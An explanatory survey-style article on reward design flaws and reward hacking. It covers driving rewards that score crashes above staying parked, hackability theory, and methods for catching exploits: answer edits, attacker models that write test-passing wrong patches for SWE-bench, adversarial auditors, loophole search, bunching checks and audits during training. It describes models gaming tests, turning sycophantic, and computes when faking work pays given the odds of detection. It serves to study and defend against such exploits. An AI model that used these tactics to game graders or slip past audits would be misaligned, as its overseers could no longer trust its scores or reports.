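| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that raises the reward |
| Missing attributes | Results people care about that don't affect the reward |
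| Redundant attributes | Results that count twice, such as car damage under both "collisions" and "repair costs" |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights adjusted until the agent behaved well |
| Incomplete description | No account of how attempts end, how long a step lasts or how rewards are discounted |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the last four is only a warning. Only one of the ten papers gave all the details needed to calculate a return.

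### Points for driving style

At least 13 of the 19 studies used shaping rewards, and two more arguably did. Their rewards favoured staying in the middle of the lane, steering straight, overtaking or not changing lanes. These habits often go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from giving a pedestrian more room. In one racing study, the researchers noted that their cars missed the best line because the reward kept them in the centre of the track.

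Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 studies. None of the eight separated the shaping from the main reward or showed that the shaping was harmless, as potential-based shaping would be. One reward gave points for distance from other vehicles, which came to 7.5 points per second on an empty road. Seven seconds of driving there outweighed the 50-point penalty for a crash.

These habits have persisted. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for heading alignment and smooth steering, and a small bonus, which a parked car would also earn, for every time step without a collision.

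### A crash against a parked car

The second check compares outcomes that almost everyone ranks the same way. Knox and colleagues used three, listed here from best to worst: a drive that reaches its destination, a car that stays parked, and a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway. Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison, and seven of those scored the crash above staying parked. The table shows three of the seven, followed by the two with the correct order.

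| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Highway driving with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Town driving with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Left turn at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving among pedestrians (LeTS-Drive) | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the LeTS-Drive crash, the paper prints −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which also fits the paper's later results.)

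The first reward gives one point per metre and subtracts about two points for a crash that takes the car out of its lane, so about two metres of driving make up for the crash. These figures depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but no reasonable change to those assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

All five rewards in the table score the successful drive highest, so a car that could always drive perfectly would have no reason to crash. The fault matters for cars that can't, including every car in training. Under the CARLA reward, a policy that crashes halfway on every trip scores higher than one that never leaves the parking space.

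If a reward function only penalizes collisions, a parked car and a successful drive both score 0. *DriveMind* (2025) points out that standing still is then often the best strategy.

### Kilometres per crash

A reward can rank the three outcomes correctly and still allow far too many crashes. The third check finds the indifference point, here the share of successful drives at which driving scores the same on average as staying parked:

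p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash) = G(parked)

where G is the total reward, without discounting. Solving for p gives

p = (G(parked) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

In an example from Knox and colleagues, a crash scores −10, staying parked −5 and a success 10. Then p = 5/20 = 0.25, or one success to three crashes. On a 1 km route, each crash comes with a third of a successful drive, plus the half route that the car covered before crashing:

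(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) · route length = (0.33 + 0.5) · 1 km = 0.83 km per crash.

If a reward ranks parking above a crash, there is a minimum distance a car must average between crashes to score better than a parked one. Seven of the rewards rank a crash above parking, so they have no such minimum. The other two set it very low, at 0.11 km per crash for the left-turn reward and 1.02 km for LeTS-Drive. Even under LeTS-Drive, by the paper's rough estimate, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still score better than a parked one.

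The comparison is a little unfair, because the human figures count only crashes reported to the police and include long stretches of easy road. The left turn is 20 metres of the hardest kind of road. But the result is just as bad per attempt. For the left turn, p is 0.83, so a car that crashes in one turn out of six scores as well as one that never enters the intersection.

The time limit affects this result too. The left-turn reward subtracts 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, so a car that waits out the 20-second limit loses 1 point. When other objects block the car's view, the limit is 60 seconds and a car that waits it out loses 3 points. If nothing else changes, driving then scores better than waiting at only about two successful turns per crash, instead of five. With a limit much above 200 seconds, a car that never found a gap would score better by crashing immediately.

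The same formula gives the penalty needed for a chosen level of safety. A standard of 2,000 km per crash, roughly the drunk teenager's level, corresponds to 100,000 successful left turns per crash. Each successful turn earns 1.8 points more than waiting, so the crash penalty would have to be about 180,000 instead of 10 to set that standard.

One objection is that a policy trained from scratch with such a penalty would learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that already drives well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. *RHyVE* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of a reward written by a language model depends on how competent the policy already is.

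Recent rewards can be just as lenient. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracts α + 0.1 · speed for a collision, with α drawn at random between 0 and 3 during training. Suppose a collision happens at a speed of 10 and ends the attempt, and the smaller terms are negligible. Driving then scores better than staying parked if the car reaches the goal more than α + 1 times per crash, a threshold between one and four. Because α is random, no single value expresses the designers' view of acceptable risk, but even the highest threshold would be far too low for a real road.

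### Listing the boundaries

The driving checks compare outcomes on either side of an event, the crash. The same approach works for any composite reward:

1. List every cap, floor, threshold and gate, and every way an attempt can end.
2. For each, write down two outcomes that differ only in which side they fall on.
3. Score both. The difference is what crossing is worth.
4. Ask whether a person would want the agent to cross at that price, including by cheating or by taking a risk.

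Endings are the easiest to miss because they are often not in the reward formula, as with the time limit at the intersection.

The reward from the first section, R(q) = min(q, 8) + 3 (if q ≥ 6) − c·q, has a bonus at q = 6 and a cap at q = 8. The agent can also stop without doing anything.

| Boundary | Outcomes compared | Worth at c = 0.5 | Worth at c = 1.1 | Would a person want this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
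| Starting work | 0 and 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.01 | Not at 1.1, if small amounts of work are useful |
| Bonus | 5.9 and 6.0 | +3.05 | +2.99 | Only if something important is complete at 6 |
| Cap | 8.0 and 8.1 | −0.05 | −0.11 | Yes, if 8 is enough |

Comparing only neighbouring outcomes can miss the best choice. At c = 1.1, going all the way to 6 earns 2.4, but the first step loses points, so a check of neighbouring outcomes would wrongly suggest that the agent will do nothing. This reward is a straight line between boundaries, so comparing the scores at 0, 6 and 8 is enough to find the best choice. A curved reward has to be checked at more values.

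The fourth step should also cover cheating, which the bonus encourages mainly in agents that can't earn it honestly. Suppose c is 0.5, and an agent that has done 5.9 units can pass them off as 6.0. If nobody notices, it nets 6.05. If someone does, it loses all its points but still bears the cost of its work, so it nets −2.95. An agent that can't do any more honest work would otherwise get 2.95, so cheating raises its average score if the chance of detection is below 34%. An agent that can finish honestly would otherwise get 6.0, so cheating raises its average score only if the chance of detection is below about 0.6%.

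### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Most designers develop rewards by trial and error instead of checking them on paper. They write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and change the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step. The true score is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The designer sets a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

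They first tested 5,196 such rewards, training ten agents on each, and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate produced rankings that barely agreed, with rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 (1 means identical orders, and values around 0 mean unrelated ones). Chance differences between training runs may explain part of this, but not all. In a repeat with 1,000 runs per setting, agents trained on one particular reward scored between about 87,000 and 102,000 over the whole of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 with 0.99.

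Next, 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings.

- 53% submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water.
- Of the 22 who tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least for the easiest placement, 68% had dropped a reward that did clearly better with some standard algorithm.
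- 97% added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

The most common mistake was to rate how good each situation was without adding up the points over time. One participant gave 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. When the food is nine steps away, even a lucky round trip earns about 9 · 0.3 on the way there, 10 for eating until thirst returns, and −9 on the way back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

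This is only one game, and an hour is not much time. But the game is far simpler than driving, and a few lines of arithmetic would have exposed the mistake.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

Checking a reward on paper can reveal faults but can't show that there are none. Skalse and colleagues distinguish the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from the proxy used in training. They call the proxy hackable if some policy A scores higher than another policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Otherwise the proxy is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy score can't lower the true reward.

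Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, with nothing in between.

That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose policy A cleans only the attic, while policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The proxy gives A 1 point and B 0.9, but the owner gets 1 from A and 1.9 from B. The cap from the first section fails in the same way when it rewards a guaranteed score more than a coin toss with a higher average quality.

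Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result still holds if the agent is limited to nearly optimal policies, or to policies with almost no randomness. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, but a neural network that can adjust its probabilities continuously is not limited to such a list.

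A proxy counts as hackable even if training would never reach the two policies or the difference is tiny, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser one. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it is hackable if its optimal policy does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

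The looser definition may be too lenient for driving. The CARLA reward could satisfy it if a flawless driver is possible, since a successful drive scores highest. But the definition does not cover the policies that occur earlier in training, and those are the policies affected when the reward ranks a crash above parking.

### Turning the preference test into a score

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how far a reward agrees with a person's rankings. Without ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

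(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. In the driving example, the reward is 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash, so a 90% chance of success with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected reward of 4. Someone who would rather stay parked than take that chance disagrees with the reward on one of the six pairs these four options form, and the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Every pair has the same weight, so a dangerous disagreement lowers the coefficient no more than a trivial one. A reward function can therefore have a high coefficient and still have the kind of fault that the indifference point reveals.

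The score seems to help designers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the resulting rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the designer had seen the score and 20% when the designer had not. With only five or six people in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Tuning was still laborious, as designers who saw the score changed weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so the researchers then trained reward models to maximize a smooth version of the score directly.

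### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write reward functions too, with many of the same faults as earlier ones. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) examined 200 model-written rewards for a racing game and found that staying near the centreline was among the ten most common components. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) tested two methods in which language models write driving rewards, and the cars had collision rates of 77% and 93%. The paper, which promotes a rival method, attributes these rates to fixed code that can't respond to what the car sees. Badly chosen weights could also cause them, and the preference test would help to distinguish the two causes.

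Automatic checks vary in how much they cover. The basic tests in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) check only that the code runs and returns the right type of output, so a reward that ranks a crash above parking would pass them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (2024) goes further and compares how the code ranks whole attempts, which avoids training an agent after every revision.

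Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for DoorKey and KeyCorridor, the grid games that Metoyer used. One reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and solved DoorKey about 5% of the time. Listing the ways an attempt can end would have revealed the problem. With Metoyer's limit of 640 steps, an agent that walks forward on half of them collects 6.4 points, while solving the game earns at most 1.

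Their automatic check trains an agent briefly and warns the language model if the average reward is above 0.5 while the success rate is below 20%. The model can then revise its code up to three times.

| Reward | DoorKey solved | KeyCorridor solved |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| First version | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Revised after seeing results | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Same, with a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
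| Same, with the list and automatic warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list of faults seems to matter more than the warnings, whose extra benefit could be due to chance. The warnings can also be wrong, because an agent may collect shaping points early and solve the game later. In a smaller test with three runs per version, removing the warning about high reward and low success raised the result on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. When language models had the list and a full description of the game from the start, revising the reward no longer reliably helped.

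Gates are easier to check automatically, because a designer can run existing rollouts through them. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) did this for rules that decide whether an AI assistant's actions comply with policy in tasks such as banking and travel booking. The gate had marked 71 successful training rollouts as violations, but 26 of them contained only legitimate actions that it had wrongly refused. This check needs no training, but it covers only what the untrained model already does. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) therefore recommends also searching for wrong answers that a grader accepts.

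## Testing a grader with edits and attackers before training

A driving reward is a formula, so a designer can find its faults with a few lines of arithmetic. When a language model judges the answers or a test suite runs them, nobody can calculate in advance what an answer will score, but a designer can give the grader answers of known quality and see which ones it rewards.

### Editing answers

The simplest test is to change one thing about an answer and score it again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did this with its medical checklists before any training. It edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases to mirror the habits of trained models, then recorded how the reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. The table compares the weighted sum, the same criteria in all-or-nothing groups, and ProRubric, which also rewrites the groups and adds failure clauses.

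| Edit | Weighted sum | Criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The paraphrase changes the score by about a point, even though it changes nothing of substance. Under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowers the score by no more than that. If the effects add up, an answer that drops this advice and names one extra item gains 6.4 points. One would therefore expect training to produce answers full of extra items, with the main decision missing or buried, which is roughly what happened in the training described earlier. The two grouped rewards did better on the edits and also did less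 damage in training.

The repairs left one fault in place. None of the seven ways of scoring the medical answers that the researchers tested took off more than 2.2 points when an edit deleted the key advice. With groups, this is probably because many groups were already incomplete, so the answer had no points left to lose in them. The small penalty may help explain why appropriateness fell below the untrained model's level under all seven.

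Edits can also test a single criterion. One of the repairs had added a relevance criterion, which the training judge marked as unmet in 54.0% of the unedited answers. Adding checklist terms raised this share to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion therefore discouraged padding but did little to discourage leaving out advice.

The researchers repeated two of the edits in other fields, where the results were harder to interpret.

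| Field | Naming an item | Adding correct material nobody asked for | Change in appropriateness after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medicine had the largest rewards for both edits and the worst outcome. But the writing reward for unrequested material was almost as large, and writing improved. The researchers suggest, without settling the question, that writing models may work extra material into the text instead of appending it. Edits can show what a grader rewards, but not whether a model that responds to the incentive will write worse answers. They also measure the incentive only around the untrained model's answers, and only for edits somebody thought to try.

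### Attacking a test suite

An attacker can find faults that nobody thought to list. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests and the developers' fixes. The attacker saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, and wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

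An attacker's patch may pass the tests because it fixes the bug. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the true fix, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable only if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the true fix. A difference is stronger evidence that a patch is wrong when it occurs on a case the bug report describes, because a patch that differs only on other cases may be a valid alternative.

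| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Difference on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the true fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last two rows are averages of three runs. The rate depends heavily on the attacker, so a low rate may only mean that the attacker was weak. The last row is closest to training, where the model doesn't see the true fix either. In that setting, 31% of the attacker's passing patches were the true fix. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 because it didn't compare passing patches with the true fix, and three of the 14 tasks it counted as hackable had passed only with the true fix. Three attacker runs and the scripts for comparing patches cost about $14 in model fees.

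Rajan applied the same comparison to data that had already trained a model. The developers of SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, trained it on 5,016 recorded attempts that had passed their tests. Rajan ran 873 of those that differed in text from the true fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as results in another order. A language model reviewed them and judged 6.9% of the 873 attempts to be wrong fixes. The share is 6.4% if only cases on which a second model agreed are counted, and 10.5% if every case that either model called wrong is counted. No person checked these verdicts. In a second training set, 16.7% behaved differently and 5.4% were judged wrong. The share of rewarded attempts that were wrong is probably closer to 7% than to 20%.

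Repairing the tests was harder than finding the faults. Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch the exploits, but 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the true fix, so they would have penalized correct work. In a run without this check, a judge model classified 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one of those repairs.

Rajan later accepted a new test only if the true fix passed it and the wrong patch failed it. This produced a valid test for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the first training set. Each test is known to block only one patch, so others may still get through. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro V2, had spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Sonnet 5.5 could still hack 23 of the 100 tasks Rajan sampled from this benchmark.

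Edits can test graders of computed results as well as graders of text. For 40 science tasks, Rajan corrupted the correct results in known ways, such as by scaling or shuffling the numbers, and ran them through the real graders. Five graders accepted a result that was clearly wrong. One of them checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table. An attacking agent with an hour per task had passed none of the 61 science tasks it finished, including four of the five tasks with these faulty graders. Attackers look for shortcuts and can miss a tolerance that is too loose.

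### Attacking and repairing checklists

The same cycle of attack and repair can improve a checklist before any training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automate it with several language models:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and serious.
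3. A repairer revises the checklist.
4. The revision stands only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A checklist that covers only the capital gives this answer full marks, so the repair adds the missing fact to the checklist. The loop stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

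Yang and colleagues tested the repaired checklists on pairs of answers, counting how often the better answer got the higher score. The average over nine test sets was 77.1%, compared with 70.1% for checklists that a model had written in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. The average dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing bad answers. The checklists hardly grew, in one case from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria, so most of the gain must have come from better criteria.

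Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on the checklists. The repaired checklists gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, sometimes narrowly. For one model, the win rate on a chat benchmark was 42.4%, only 0.3 percentage points above the best rival. None of these comparisons counts exploits directly.

This method misses compensation because it counts an attack as successful only if the answer gets full marks. An answer that fails the most important of ten equally weighted criteria and meets the other nine still earns 90% of the reward, and the medical checklists encouraged this kind of answer. A designer could close this gap by also looking for bad answers that outscore a good one.

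### Training a detector against an attacker

If the grader is a reward model, it may contain more information than its score reveals. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The Hacker learns to write answers that score highly without looking suspicious to the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability, A, that an answer is genuine. In the main training run, the policy then receives

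adjusted reward = reward · A^γ,

where γ sets how severe the adjustment is.

In a test on high-scoring answers, genuine answers had an average reward of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, so the reward barely distinguished them. The Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a genuine answer with these average values keeps a reward of 0.72, and an exploit keeps 0.04.

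Beigi and colleagues tested this on several models. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Programs that game the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
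| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The adjustment prevented nearly all the increase in sycophancy, but gaming remained almost five times as common as before training. The Auditor also has to be set up for the kind of exploit it is meant to detect. Its detection score was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing, when it was transferred between code gaming and the other kinds of exploit. The method also needs access to the reward model's internals, so it can't protect a test suite or a judge available only as a service.

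The multiplication can also backfire when rewards are negative, as they can be with many reward models. With a reward of −4 and the same estimates, the genuine answer would get −3.2 and the exploit −0.2, so the exploit would score higher. A designer would have to shift the rewards above zero before multiplying.

### Small training runs as a search

A short training run can serve as the attacker. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. They made 32 of these by taking real regulations and removing amendments that had closed known loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model reads the rules and the scoring system and writes a plan for scoring well. Its instructions never mention loopholes. A second language model simulates what would happen and awards the points.

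When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system adds a rule to close it, and training continues under the longer list. After ten rounds of six plans each, the trained model had found loopholes matching 61.25% of the historical amendments.

Most of this did not require training. Drawing 60 plans from the untrained model, without feedback, matched 53.75%, though the model may have read about some of the historical loopholes, which are public knowledge. In 20 systems set in fictional worlds, sampling did better than training, with 60.6% against 52.1%. A designer with a small budget could therefore start by sampling many plans from an existing model and train only if that finds nothing.

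SocioHack also covers clustering at thresholds, such as inflating a reported figure until it exactly meets a limit. This is one of ten types of loophole that Liu and colleagues planted in the 40 invented systems, so the 61.25% figure does not include it.

Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five of the historical systems, and new loopholes kept appearing despite repeated patching, between 12 and 65 per system. The best scores came in the first half of training, and in three of the five systems within the first dozen rounds. Many patches banned the wording or visible form of a plan but left the incentive unchanged, so the model produced a similar plan in more compliant language. Moving the bonus in the first section's worked example from 6 units to 7 would be a patch of this kind, because at a cost of 1.1 per unit the agent would then stop at exactly 7.

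Making the penalties up to 20 times as large did not help much either. It delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. By the last of the 100 rounds, no plans passed the checks in four of the five systems, and 17% passed in the fifth. The accumulated patches may have been blocking nearly all plans by then, including legitimate ones, but the experiment did not measure this.

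A language model simulates the outcome of each plan, so a loophole found this way is a hypothesis about real regulations for an expert to check.

### Scores just past a threshold

Economists can detect gaming without knowing how people do it. If a threshold doesn't affect anyone's behaviour, about as many results should fall just below it as just above. A gap below the threshold and a pile-up above it, known as bunching, suggest that people are adjusting their results to clear it.

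Teachers in New York used to grade their own school's students on the Regents Examinations, the state's high school exit exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) found too few scores just below the pass marks and too many at or just above them. It estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs. The bunching disappeared after grading reforms that included ending the re-grading of near misses and having teachers from other schools mark the papers.

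A designer can look for the same pattern in the records of a pilot training run. Suppose a reward adds a bonus at 6 units of work, and the designer expects from the overall distribution that about 100 rollouts will fall between 5.8 and 6.0 and another 100 between 6.0 and 6.2. If the actual numbers are 20 and 180, the bonus probably moved about 80 rollouts over the threshold.

Rollouts may bunch just above a bonus threshold because the agent did a little more honest work, which the bonus is meant to encourage, or because it faked the last tenth of a unit. Measuring the same work in a second way can distinguish the two, much as outside graders did in New York. Bunching at a cap may also be harmless if the designer wants the agent to stop there.

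The check also misses exploits that land far beyond the threshold, like the GPU kernel with the fake 283-fold speed-up. It needs a measured quantity behind the pass mark, so it doesn't work if the grader returns only a yes or no. It also needs rollouts from a policy that has already responded to the incentive, and an untrained model hasn't done so yet.

### Auditing answers during training

No search before training finds every exploit, so it also makes sense to check some answers during training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a test that is easy to run but that a model can game, and a stronger check that takes too many resources to run on every answer. The designer must choose which passing answers to check and what reward to give those that turn out to be exploits.

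In one of the paper's two environments, the model solves programming problems in groups of 16 attempts. Passing the quick test earns 3.5 points, and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. The table shows the advantages, before division by the standard deviation, in a group with four exploits and twelve failures.

| Treatment of the exploits | Advantage of an exploit | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
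| Not caught | +2.25 | −0.75 |
| Caught and scored 0.5, like a failure | 0 | 0 |
| Caught and scored −2.5 | −2.25 | +0.75 |

Scoring the exploits as failures makes all 16 rewards equal, so the model gets no training signal against the exploits. Giving them a reward of −2.5 puts them as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, which exactly reverses the advantages they would produce if scored as passes.

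GRPO magnifies rare successes, as it did with the copied GPU kernels. An exploit has an advantage of about 3.8 if it is the only pass in a group of 16 answers, compared with 0.6 if twelve of the 16 pass. Li and colleagues therefore check whole groups, starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, until they have covered a third of all passing answers.

At the start of training, the model already used exploits in about a quarter of its attempts. With this rule, exploits almost disappeared within about ten steps in all three runs. When Li and colleagues checked groups in random order, with the same penalty and share of passing answers, exploits made up 36–52% of attempts by the end. Random order also required nearly twice as many checks, because the number of checks rises with the number of passing answers, and exploits kept passing. The original rule also failed when it covered only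 10% of the passing answers, leaving exploits at 40% and 45% in two runs, but it worked at 20%.

Li and colleagues can often tell in advance whether an auditing plan will work. They collect answers to about 1,000 problems from the starting model, apply the plan, and add up the advantages that the exploits would receive. A negative total predicts that training will suppress the exploits. This prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they had recorded it beforehand. The method requires a starting model that already uses exploits, since otherwise there are no advantages to add up.

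The advantage of audits during training over edits and attackers is that they cover the exploits the model actually uses, including ones nobody foresaw. But they can't reveal a fault until the model has begun to exploit it, and they are only as good as the stronger check. Li and colleagues worked with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters and assumed that this check was reliable. For real software, the stronger check might be a fuller test suite, and Rajan's results suggest that such suites can accept wrong patches too. Training would then favour whatever both checks miss, so the stronger check also needs testing with edits and attackers before training.
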